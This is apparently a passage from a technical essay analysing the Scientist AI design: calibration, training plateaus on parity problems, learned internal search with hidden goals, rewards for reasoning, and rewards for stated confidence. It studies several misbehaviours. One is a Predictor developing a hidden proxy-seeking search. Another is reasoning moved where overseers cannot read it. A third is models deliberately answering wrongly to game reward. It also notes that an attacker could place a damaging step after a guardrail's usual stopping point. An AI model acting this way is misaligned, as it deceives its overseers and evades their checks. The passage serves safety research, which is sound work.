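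Bengio and colleagues prove that their Predictor is epistemically cautious under a convergence assumption. The assumption is that as training continues, a margin δ shrinks to zero, and so does the share of queries on which the Predictor misses the exact posterior by more than δ. Every failure of caution involves an error larger than ρ/2, so once δ is smaller than ρ/2, the share of failures is at most the share of queries with errors larger than δ, which goes to zero.

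The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the Predictor approaches the right answer on almost every query. A network that never learns an important theory could violate this assumption, and the proof gives no reason why training should prevent that. The guarantee also covers the distribution of queries, not each query. The paper allows that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries, which it compares to the untested conditions in which a well-established scientific theory turns out to be wrong. It leaves the size of the error at a given compute budget to future work, so a developer can't use the result to work out how much training would make δ small enough.

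### What measurements have found

Scientists have tested networks that do something close to amortized Bayesian inference. In simulation-based inference, a researcher has a program that simulates a process, such as an epidemic, but has no formula for the probability of the observed data under given settings of the program. A network can learn the posterior over those settings from many simulated runs.

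*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured the expected coverage of several families of such methods, along with older ones that don't use neural networks. To measure expected coverage, a researcher draws settings at random, simulates data from them, and uses the method to compute a region that should contain the true settings with a probability of, say, 95%. If the region contains them less than 95% of the time over many repetitions, the method is overconfident. The paper found that every method it tested could be overconfident.

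One of these methods, neural posterior estimation, minimizes log loss on simulated examples. This kind of training led to hedging in the two-bit example, but it isn't enough to prevent overconfidence. A likely reason is that simulations are often slow, so the network is trained on too few of them and overfits, as the older image classifiers did.

Hermans and colleagues also found that averaging several networks gives more reliable posteriors. This can happen in the two-bit example if some networks have settled on (0,0) and others on (1,1), because their average gives weight to both pairs and none to the impossible ones. In 2022, Delaunoy and others in the same group proposed a different remedy for a method that trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of settings and data from mismatched ones. They add a penalty that pushes the classifier towards answers that are, on average, less confident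 than the exact ones.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) includes this work and argues that exact posteriors are unattainable but that avoiding overconfidence is a realistic aim. In science, an overconfident posterior can rule out the true theory, whereas one that is too spread out only fails to rule out some false ones. The 2021 tests predate some methods based on other kinds of generative model.

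#### Language models

Language models learn to predict text by minimizing log loss over vast amounts of data, which favours calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The two matched closely after training on text, but less closely after further training to prepare the model for users. This later training rewards answers that people rate highly, so Błasiok and colleagues' theorem no longer applies.

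In a multiple-choice question, the probability of a single letter is the probability of an answer. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that elsewhere a model's confidence in its next word can differ from its confidence in the answer. A model may be almost certain of its next word and still be unsure of the answer, as when it begins a reply with "The". It may also spread its probability over several ways of phrasing one answer that it gets right every time. *Position* also cites evidence that language models don't, in general, update their forecasts as a Bayesian would. If a Bayesian gives the next observation a 60% chance of being a 1, then imagining that observation and updating on it must leave the forecast at 60% on average. Experiments in 2024 found that pretrained language models often break this rule. The forecasts of a model that breaks it can't all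 be exact posteriors from a single prior, though they may still be calibrated.

Calibration looks much worse on very hard questions, partly because of how the questions were chosen. In Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions released in January 2025, models had to state their confidence along with each answer. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points for every model in the published results, including GPT-4o, which answered directly, and o1, which first worked through a long chain of reasoning. But the organizers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. On a test of only those 300, its average confidence would be 70% and its accuracy zero. Such a test can show that models fail to recognize unusually difficult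 questions, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of their calibration on questions that weren't filtered this way.

Questions with a computable answer avoid this problem, because developers can generate as many as they like before seeing any model's replies and check the answers afterwards. For example, developers could test models on whether 40-digit numbers are prime, and compare the replies each model gives immediately with those it gives after reasoning. They could include models that were rewarded for calibrated confidence. They could also use numbers from a source that was not in a network's training data, which would show whether its forecasts depend on the digits or only on a base rate learned in training.

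## Whether training a fixed-depth network stops at the spread-out answer

A network that answers 50% to a question it can't work out may be perfectly calibrated, but training doesn't necessarily stop there. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which may lead towards a network that computes the answer. The clearest evidence comes from a puzzle whose rule is easy to apply but hard to find.

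In a sparse parity problem, each question is a string of n random binary digits, of which only k matter. The answer is "yes" if those k digits add up to an odd number. The relevant positions stay the same from one question to the next, but the learner sees only strings and answers and has to discover the positions. (Goldreich and Levin's hard-core bit uses the same kind of sum with a new secret for every question, which leaves no fixed rule to learn.)

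With 50 digits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible rules. Each wrong rule gives the right answer half the time, so 20 examples are usually enough to rule out all the wrong ones. Finding the right rule is still difficult, because a rule with two of the three positions right is correct exactly half the time, the same as a rule with none right. The best log loss any wrong rule can achieve is therefore 1 bit, the same as answering 50% every time.

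### A plateau at the coin flip

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained small networks on strings of 10, 20 or 30 digits with two, three or four relevant positions. They tried fifteen network configurations, batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, and three loss functions, including log loss. For every combination, some learning rate let at least 5 of 25 runs reach perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, also learned the rule, but only with batches of at least 16.

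In nearly all the architectures, training stayed at the hedged answer for a long time, with error close to that of a coin flip. The error then fell sharply. Two of the wider networks improved steadily from the start, so the length of the plateau depends on the architecture as well as the question.

Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and found evidence against the idea that a plateau followed by a sudden drop is blind search finally getting lucky. Blind search is more likely to succeed on its first guess than at any later moment, so some runs should have finished very early, but none finished far ahead of the median. They also found that the random starting weights largely determined how long a run took, while the random choice of examples made little difference.

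The simplest example of what happens instead is a single unit that adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive. Each digit is written as +1 or −1, so the answer is the product of the k relevant digits, and every weight starts at 1. The average push that training gives a weight is the correlation between whether the total is positive and the answer multiplied by that weight's digit. A relevant digit cancels out of the answer, leaving a product of k − 1 digits, while an irrelevant one makes it a product of k + 1 digits. Whether the total is positive correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones, so the weights on relevant digits get a stronger push.

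With 31 digits and four relevant positions, the average gradient has a size of about 0.0025 for a relevant weight and 0.0003 for any other. The gradient from a single example is 1, −1 or 0, so it takes roughly 100,000 examples before the difference is as large as the random scatter in the average. The unit can't compute the parity alone, but its average gradient shows which positions matter while the loss has barely changed.

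Barak and colleagues also analysed a simpler network exactly, with a simpler loss than log loss. Suppose there are 300 digits in three blocks of 100, with one relevant digit in each block. The network computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the three sums together. All its weights start at 1. On average, training doesn't change the irrelevant weights, and it raises each relevant weight at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three relevant weights equal w, that rate is w², so w = 1/(1 − t) after training time t.

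| Training time | Weight on each relevant digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 30 | 99.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled, but an edge of 0.2 percentage points over chance lowers the loss by only about a hundred-thousandth of a bit, because the reduction grows with the square of the edge. Barak and colleagues prove that, for networks of this kind with at least three blocks, the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

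Transformers show a similar pattern on other tasks. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 random numbers, copy the first, and then write the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. The network soon learned the copying. Its loss then hardly fell for about a hundred steps, while its attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier inputs to use for each output, gradually moved towards the right pairs.

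The attention was the bottleneck. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right pairs by ten from the start, the network learned sooner, and when they halved it, the plateau lasted longer. Starting with already trained attention removed the plateau, but starting with other trained parts did not. During the plateau, the network also tended to repeat one number. That doesn't necessarily mean it was confident, because it always output its most probable number, and that number can be the same at every position even when the probabilities are spread almost evenly.

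Gopalani and Hu found the same repetition early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. This suggests that large models go through similar phases, but it doesn't show that training later replaces any particular hedged answer with a computed one.

Training also can't cross every plateau of this kind. With noisy answers, gradient descent on any architecture needs at least on the order of n^k computational steps to learn a rule that depends on k of n digits. For 1,000 digits and 20 relevant positions, there are about 3 × 10^41 possible rules, so in practice the network would never stop hedging. If the answers contain no errors, ordinary algebra can find the rule from little more than 1,000 examples, and a shallow network could then apply it, so the obstacle is the training method.

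### When the gradient carries almost no signal

The signal becomes far weaker if any subset of the digits may be the relevant one. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) shows that the gradient then hardly depends on which subset is right, however complex the network. This is because different parities are uncorrelated. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^d parities of d digits add up to at most 1, so the average square is at most 2^(−d). For 256 digits, a typical correlation is at most about 3 × 10^(−39). Training usually keeps about seven significant digits or fewer, so rounding would erase a signal this small.

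Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that, in a model of training where gradients are only approximate, a gradient-based method would need exponentially many steps to learn such a rule. Abbe and Sandon point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that stochastic gradient descent could still learn parities, because a suitably designed algorithm can reconstruct the rule from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' result is still strong evidence about ordinary training, which isn't designed to do this.

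Cryptographic functions behave similarly. The discrete logarithm of a number y to a base g is how many times you combine g with itself to reach y, in a number system that wraps around. *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (2023) proves that when a network is trained to predict whether this count is odd or even, the gradient carries negligible information about the target in any such system with a prime number of elements. Many of these systems protect encrypted messages and digital signatures, so training's failure on them is unsurprising.

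The result also holds when the logarithm is easy to compute. If combining means adding and the numbers wrap around at 17, the logarithm of 13 to the base 5 is 6, because six fives make 30, which is 13 more than 17. A few steps of arithmetic give the answer for any y, but gradient-based training still can't efficiently learn whether the logarithm is odd or even when the prime is large. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the analysis to any family of rules that is nearly pairwise independent, meaning the answer to one question reveals almost nothing about the answer to another unless one knows the rule.

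Limited depth can also keep a network hedging. The primality test for a 40-digit number needs about 133 squarings, each starting from the previous result, and nobody knows how to do them in parallel. A network with 100 layers would have too few even if each layer did one squaring. But it can divide by many small primes in parallel, so training might bring it to a screened answer, such as a 9% chance of being prime for numbers with no divisor below 100.

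A hard-core bit, a parity over an unknown subset of 256 digits, and a sparse parity that training is about to solve all produce calibrated forecasts near 50% and a flat loss of 1 bit, so a developer watching the loss can't easily tell them apart.

### Text prediction has no ceiling at the writer's ability

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. As in the similar example from Arnon and colleagues, the page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict them.

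There are roughly 10^297 primes with 300 digits, so a predictor that can't factor loses about 987 bits on the first prime in a line. One that could factor would lose only about 1 bit, because it wouldn't know which of the two primes the author put first.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which perhaps no human could have predicted. People spend hours polishing passages that a model has to predict in one pass through its layers. The loss also rewards a model for predicting which mistakes people will make, which takes more skill than making them. He concludes that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

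This conclusion is correct, since log loss always rewards a computation that reveals a definite answer. But Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't succeed at the factoring task when the two primes are of any significant size. Several readers of the post objected that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a particular system can achieve, and that the system's architecture and limits matter more. Defenders answered that the argument was only that the reward for improvement doesn't run out.

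Both sides can be right, because the loss can reward a sharper answer even when the network can't reach it. Whether a hedged answer remains after training depends on how well the best network of a given depth could do and on whether training finds that network.

| Question | Would unlimited computation lower the loss? | Could a network of about 100 layers do it in one pass? | Does gradient training find that network? |
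|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 3 unknown positions among 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a plateau |
| Parity of any unknown subset of 256 digits | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Full test of whether a 40-digit number is prime | Yes | Not by any known method | No |
| Factors of a 600-digit product of two primes | Yes | Not by any known method | No |
| A hard-core bit | Yes | No, if one-way functions exist | No |

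The entries in the last two columns can change. A deeper network can carry out longer chains of computation, longer training can get past longer plateaus, and better training methods may supply a signal where plain gradient descent has none. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most useful as a warning that hedging on a given question may be temporary.

### What favours a learned search procedure

A network that leaves the plateau on a parity problem has learned one specialized calculation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, examines whether training also produces general internal search. It uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned algorithm that itself performs optimization. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, partly because it is hard to define an optimizer precisely enough to recognize one inside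 a network.

Their main argument is about diversity. Suppose a network faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can apply P bits of optimization in total, where each bit halves the set of responses still under consideration. It can spend all of them on tuning a response for each situation in advance, or spend some on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own whenever the network runs. If building the procedure takes f(x) bits, the total for each situation is

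(P − f(x))/N + x

Search is therefore worthwhile when N is larger than f(x)/x. For example, a procedure that contributes 20 bits and takes 100,000 bits to build is worth building if there are more than 5,000 kinds of situation. The model assumes that the effort of building the procedure doesn't depend on how varied the situations are, and Hubinger and colleagues present it only as a toy model.

They discuss several other influences:

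- *Compression.* A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a short program that can solve any maze, so a bias towards simple solutions favours search even if training contains only one maze.
- *Modelling people.* People pursue goals, and a network that can represent their reasoning may reuse the same machinery for its own search.
- *Reachability.* Training improves a network in small steps, so it may miss a search procedure that gives no benefit until most of its parts are in place.
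- *Capacity and memory.* Larger networks can represent more algorithms, and the ability to store intermediate results gives an algorithm more time to finish.
- *A penalty on running time.* If computation at answer time is costly, training has more reason to work out useful shortcuts in advance.
- *Search written by the developers.* A program that already searches, such as the tree search in strong Go programs, leaves less for the network to gain by learning to search.

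The Scientist AI Predictor has to answer questions on any subject, including what human and artificial agents will do, which favours search. But it keeps no memory between queries, and the Explainer does some of the exploring outside the single fast pass, which both count against search. The parity experiments weaken the reachability obstacle, because training gradually built a rule that gave almost no benefit until it was nearly complete, though a three-digit parity is far simpler than a search procedure.

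Hubinger and colleagues warn that if search does develop under a time penalty, training may favour a version that optimises a proxy for the intended objective, because the proxy is faster to use. The Predictor's search, for example, might rank answers by how closely they resemble past correct ones, which is quicker than checking whether they are true.

### Two replies from the Scientist AI papers

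In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue against hidden goals partly with the scarcity argument described earlier, that any computation spent on a hidden plan makes some prediction worse. They also rely on the prior, which halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. Ten bits of instructions for a hidden agent would therefore make a theory 1,024 times less probable.

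The penalty from the prior applies to the theories the system uses to explain the world. A search procedure would be in the network's weights, which stochastic gradient descent selects differently, so the factor of 1,024 doesn't apply to the procedure.

The scarcity argument has a gap as well. In a network with a fixed stack of layers, computation can't move from one question to another. "What is 2 + 2?" passes through the same layers as a question about protein folding, and any extra computation in those layers needn't make the answer to the sum worse. The questions do share weights, though. A hidden plan would take up some weights that could have computed something else, but this might make predictions only slightly worse. For example, if a predictor that divides by the 78,498 primes below a million cuts back to the 25 primes below 100, its log loss rises by only 0.019 bits.

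Some of the argument still holds. A plan that never improves predictions is at least a slight burden, and the parity experiments show that training can act on differences too small to see in the loss. But scarce resources may even favour a search that does improve predictions.

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider whether the impossibility of exact inference makes the Predictor unsafe. They argue that limited approximation may be a reason for caution but doesn't by itself create a reward for steering the world. It leads to higher loss or more uncertainty, and training never scores a Predictor on what happens after somebody uses its answers.

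This reply is right about what the training signal contains. A network that learns to divide by small primes does so because it lowers the loss, regardless of how anyone later uses the answers. Pressure to compute is different from pressure to pursue goals. But the reply doesn't show that there is no pressure to compute. Log loss creates that pressure on every question where a feasible computation would sharpen the forecast.

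Bengio and colleagues do consider the case where an optimizer emerges anyway. They argue, as for any other dangerous Predictor, that few networks at a given loss would make the coordinated errors needed for serious harm. An appendix combines four quantities to bound the share of networks at each loss level that are dangerous after training. One of them, K, limits how far training can raise that share. It measures how well the quantities that training responds to, such as gradients, would predict which networks at the same loss are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect K to be small because nothing in the training data labels a network as dangerous.

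The three-block parity network is a useful test of this expectation. With random weights, the largest weight would fall on the relevant digit in all three blocks about once in a million times. Training from equal weights puts it there every time, yet halfway through training, the best log loss achievable from the network's answers is still about 1 bit. Training can therefore concentrate on a very rare kind of network with almost no visible change in the loss. In this example, the rare trait is useful for prediction and the gradient points towards it. A plan for harm with no predictive use would have no such link to the gradient, so K might well be small for it. A general search procedure could be useful on many questions, but it is disputed whether it also tends to be dangerous.

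The appendix proposes testing this by comparing networks with the same loss to see whether gradients or similar quantities predict which of them belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. The paper contains no such experiment, but small networks with a known hidden rule would be a natural place to start.

### How much networks compute in one pass

Training has already moved large language models well beyond hedging at fixed depth. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had models answer competition maths problems immediately, without a chain of thought (the steps they usually write out first). He then calculated how long a typical contestant would take on problems that a model had an even chance of solving. For Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, this time was about 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling roughly every nine months.

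Opus 4.5 itself estimated the contestants' times, so the figure in minutes is rough. If the trend continued, the best models would have reached about nine minutes by the end of 2026. Models that write out their steps and use tools have improved faster. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, found that the length of task that agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is about sevenfold growth a year, compared with 2.5-fold for answers in a single pass, although METR's agents worked on a different range of tasks.

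Greenblatt also found that some models did better when the prompt repeated the problem or added filler, such as a string of consecutive numbers, before the answer. With such additions, Opus 4.5 went from about 45% to 51% correct. The network may use the extra positions for more computation. Or the models may be responding to the prompt's statement that the filler would provide extra space to process the problem, since models often respond to wording that suggests a correct answer is expected. Telling the models that the filler was a distraction would help separate the two explanations.

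In a follow-up in January 2026, Greenblatt tested how many facts a model could chain together in one pass. To name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death, for example, the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of such two-step questions and about a third of those with three steps. None of the models he tested did much better than chance on four-step questions.

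These tests measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether a network generated and tested candidates or used a learned shortcut, or whether it hedges sensibly on the problems it gets wrong. They do show that newer models can work out some answers in a single pass that earlier models could only guess at.

A different approach is to measure the longest chain of dependent steps an architecture can compute without passing through something people can read, such as written text. Google DeepMind researchers led by Jonah Brown-Cohen proposed this measure in 2026 and called it opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a specific metric that AI companies could report.

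In a standard transformer, each layer reads only from the layer below, so filler adds room for parallel work but not for more sequential steps. An architecture that passed its hidden states from step to step would allow more sequential steps, and would also provide the memory that Hubinger and colleagues expect to favour internal search. With enough such steps, a Predictor could do all 133 squarings before answering and would no longer need to hedge about whether a number is prime.

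## Extra computation at answer time and how it is rewarded

A network with 100 layers can't do 133 squarings in one pass, but it can do them over many passes if it writes down each result and reads it back. Language models that reason in writing work this way. Each token they write triggers another pass through all the layers, so a 2,000-token thought allows far longer chains of dependent steps than a single pass. The model can then compute more on some questions than on others, and revise a hedged answer as it works. It might start with a 1.09% probability that a 40-digit number is prime, write out a primality test and end close to 0 or 100%. For this to happen reliably, training has to reward thoughts that help.

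### Paying for a thought in bits

Log loss can supply this reward without a human grader. The model predicts a piece of text twice, once straight away and once after writing a thought. The reward for the thought is

log(probability of the true text after the thought) − log(probability of the true text without it)

Suppose a text reveals whether a 40-digit number is prime. A thought that correctly tests the number gets a reward of 6.5 bits if it is prime, because the probability of the true answer rises from 1.09% to nearly 100%. If the number isn't prime, the reward is 0.016 bits. The average reward is 0.086 bits, which equals the average loss of the hedged answer. A thought that makes the model sure of a wrong answer gets a large negative reward, and one that changes nothing gets zero.

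*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to ordinary web text. An open language model with 7 billion weights wrote several short thoughts after every token, and a small added network set how much to rely on the prediction made after each thought. Training made a thought more likely if it improved prediction of the next few tokens more than the average thought at the same place. Without training on the tests, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense. The thoughts barely helped with the typical token, and most of the gain came on hard ones, such as the name of the theorem that a proof uses next. This makes sense because a calibrated model that is already 99% sure of the next token can gain only about 0.08 bits from thinking about it.

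In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) also trained a model to reason before predicting the next token, but gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On the hardest tokens, the trained model was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for direct prediction and 1.4% for the same model reasoning first before this training. A 0/1 reward doesn't encourage calibrated predictions. If the next word is "steps" 60% of the time and "examples" 40% of the time, the model gets the highest average reward by always answering "steps", and it gains nothing from representing the 40% chance of "examples".

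Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, kept the log-loss reward. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a position in a document and show the model only the text before it.
2. Have the model write 16 thoughts, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
3. For each thought, compute the log-probability the model now gives to the true next token.
4. Subtract the log-probability that a second network gives to the same token without any thought. This network is a slow-moving average of the model's own past weights.
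5. Subtract the average reward of the 16 thoughts from each one's reward.
6. Adjust the weights so that above-average thoughts become more likely, with a cap on how far one update can go.

The no-thought score in step 4 is the same for all 16 thoughts, so it cancels in step 5. The update therefore compares the thoughts only with one another, not with the no-thought score. If every thought at some position makes the prediction worse, training still favours the least harmful one.

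Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RLP on a model with 1.7 billion weights. It raised the model's average score on a set of maths and science exams from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After further training on worked solutions and maths problems, the RLP model scored 42.5% and the other 39.9%. In another comparison, ordinary training used as much computation as RLP, which meant 35 times as much text, and RLP still scored higher, 43.4% to 38.0%.

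Exam scores don't reveal whether the thoughts led to well-spread probabilities. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured this by training the same models with a 0/1 reward or with the log-probability of the correct answer. For a model with 3 billion weights on competition maths, the results were:

| Measure | 0/1 reward | Log-probability reward |
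|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer is correct | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| Randomly drawn answer is correct | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| Perplexity of the correct answer (lower is better) | 13.9 | 2.2 |

Perplexity converts the log loss per token into an equivalent number of equally likely options. The two models were equally good at finding the answer, but the one trained on 0/1 rewards was often confidently wrong. The one trained on log loss spread its probability over several plausible answers, so its sampled answers were right less often. This training led it both to reason and to hedge over what its reasoning left uncertain.

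The reward didn't always produce reasoning, though. On mathematical proofs, where the text to predict is long, the same model's thoughts shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and its log loss matched that of a model trained without thoughts. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues forced the thoughts to stay long, predictions got worse. Long thoughts may need more training, since another group used about ten times as much and beat the no-thought model on long answers. Or the model may reason inside its layers while it works through the long proof, in which case log loss would be rewarding computation that nobody can read.

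Some developers aim to have models answer without writing out their thoughts. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes training in stages, the last of which uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction. Each answer then takes less computation, but the reasoning moves from text into the model's layers.

### The Explainer: search in readable statements

The Scientist AI design replaces free-form thoughts with the Explainer's statements, which are either true or false. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let the Explainer arrange these statements in a structure, such as a chain. The Predictor randomly assigns each statement a truth value, using its own probability that the statement is true, and then answers the query as if those truth values held. The system averages these answers over several sets of statements.

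Suppose the Predictor's quick answer to a mathematical conjecture is 60%. The Explainer then proposes a lemma that would make up most of a proof. The Predictor gives the lemma 90%, the conjecture 95% if the lemma is true, and the conjecture 20% if it is false. The weighted average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%, or 87.5%. Estimating this average from only 25 random draws of whether the lemma is true would typically give an error of four or five points. A reasoner with coherent probabilities would have answered 87.5% at first, so the gap between 60% and 87.5% is a sign of computation that the quick answer left out.

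Averaging the probabilities also never gives a higher log loss than single lines of argument do on average. If one argument leads to a probability of 90% for a true statement and another leads to 30%, their average log loss is 0.94 bits, while the averaged forecast of 60% has a log loss of 0.74 bits. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove the same inequality for thoughts in general.

Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for saving computation and not an independent source of truth, because the Predictor evaluates everything it proposes. For example, the quick answer gave the licence plate number 7,614,829 a 22% chance of being prime. If the Explainer proposes "271 divides this number", the Predictor can confirm it with one division, and the answer becomes 0. Finding 271 is the hard part, since it is the 58th prime. The design therefore rewards search openly, because people can read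 the candidates and repeat the test.

Searching outside the Predictor reduces but doesn't remove the benefit of a hidden search inside it. A Predictor that finds 271 within its layers answers correctly without help, and log loss still rewards that. The Explainer is also a trained network, and a statement such as "271 divides this number" shows what it found but not how it found it. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with written thoughts, because nobody can be sure that the thoughts accurately describe the model's internal processing.

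Rewarding thoughts by how well they predict a fixed text seems compatible with the rule that Scientist AI training must ignore the effects of released answers, because the reward depends on text that already exists and not on what a user does next.

#### When a good argument should raise doubt

In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. Favoring short explanations acts as a rough penalty on computation, but reducing uncertainty is a more doubtful target.

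Suppose a guardrail estimates a 5% chance that a program will do damage, an entropy of 0.29 bits. An explanation that a reputable company published the program lowers the estimate to 2%. Another explanation, that the program can rewrite its own scripts, raises the estimate to 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits. A search for the explanation that leaves the least uncertainty would keep the first and drop the second, even if 40% of such programs do cause damage.

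Log loss scores the second explanation very differently. The explanation gains 3 bits when the program does cause damage, because the probability assigned to damage rises from 5% to 40%, and loses 0.66 bits when it doesn't. If the 40% is right, the average gain is 0.80 bits.

Sound evidence reduces uncertainty on average, so low entropy is a reasonable sign that a method of explaining works. But it is a misleading way to choose among explanations for a single query, because picking the most decisive of ten noisy arguments produces overconfidence even when each is unbiased. Averaging over sampled explanations avoids some of this, but it is better to train the Explainer on the log-probability of known outcomes. Many of the statements that matter most to a guardrail, such as those about what a person intends, never have a recorded outcome. The entropy target is most tempting for these statements,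 and also hardest to check.

### Deciding when to stop

A reward for helpful thoughts doesn't limit how long they are. In 2016, Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, an early method for limiting computation. After each step, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it stops once these numbers add up to almost 1. Its answer is a weighted average of the results from all the steps. Training adds a penalty that grows with the number of steps.

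PonderNet, which Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2021, stops at random, with a probability that the network computes at each step. Training minimizes the average loss over the possible stopping times, plus a penalty for departing from a preset pattern, such as a 10% chance of stopping at each step, which gives ten steps on average. Each step's answer has its own loss, so a network that tends to stop at step three must learn to give a sensible hedged answer there.

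Reasoning models now end their thinking by writing a marker, and developers use the reward to influence how long the thinking runs. Moonshot reported in January 2025 that its Kimi k1.5 model's responses grew rapidly during reinforcement learning. The developers then rewarded shorter correct answers to a problem more than longer correct ones, and penalized long wrong answers. This favours giving up early on problems that look hopeless, but it doesn't require the model to say that it has given up.

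With log loss, the penalty for each token and the gain from thinking can both be measured in bits. A 2,048-token thought that settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question reduces the loss by 1 bit, so it is worth writing only if the penalty is less than about 0.0005 bits per token. This is the earlier break-even rule applied to written thoughts.

To apply the rule before writing the thought, a model has to estimate the gain. Russell and Wefald, whose theory of choosing computations is known as rational metareasoning, did this for game-playing programs, using records of how much a move's evaluation had changed after further search in earlier positions.

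Such an estimate is an average over computations that look alike. For the licence plate number, dividing by 271 settles the question and dividing by 269 doesn't, but nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, so the estimated chance of success is about 1 in 270 for each. That average is correct, but it can't identify the useful division. A more accurate estimate would itself take computation, and finding out for certain which division will succeed means doing the divisions.

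Zelikman and colleagues' model writes a thought of fixed length at every token, including those that are already obvious. A small network sets how much weight each thought gets, but only after the thought is written, so it saves no computation. The researchers suggest making that judgment before the thought, but expect this to be harder.

RLP's results also show how a cautious rule can go wrong. Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied the maximum length of a thought and measured the average exam score:

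| Maximum thought length | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model before RLP | 34.2% |
| 64 tokens | 11.5% |
| 2,048 tokens | 42.17% |
| 4,096 tokens | 42.21% |

Short thoughts did much worse than no training on thoughts, probably because the limit cut them off before they reached anything useful. A rule that tried a little thinking first, and continued only if it helped, would have stopped there. The one-step-at-a-time rule that stopped the primality test too early has the same weakness. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens gained 0.04 points.

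A learned stopping rule is also limited by the questions it was trained on. A program whose first thousand steps are routine looks like one that is safe throughout, so an attacker can put the damaging step after the point where the guardrail usually stops checking.

### Scoring the confidence a model states

After a long thought, a model usually gives one answer and not a probability for every possible answer. Developers can ask it to state its confidence in that answer, but a 0/1 reward for correctness gives it no reason to do so honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score:

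reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (stated confidence − the same 1 or 0)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues note that a written answer is already right or wrong, and that p describes the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computation.

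Log loss alone would fail here, although it works for predicting a fixed text, because a model that states an answer and a confidence determines which claim is scored. It can give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and get a log loss of zero. Adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer doesn't fix this. With natural logarithms, an honest answer that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of p − H(p), where H is the binary entropy. This is negative when p is below about 65%, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which gets zero, is rewarded more.

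Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards give a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The reward must be a proper scoring rule, and when the stated confidence is almost zero, it must be at least as high for a correct answer as for a wrong one. Log loss plus 1 fails because the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. The Brier version passes as long as the Brier term is weighted no more heavily than the correctness term. On practical datasets, they found that models do learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose under rewards that fail this test.

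They also constructed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives c for a correct answer stated with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.13 on average by reporting 90% confidence instead of 70%, but only 0.05 by reporting 50%. Such a reward would suit a guardrail, where overconfidence is usually worse.

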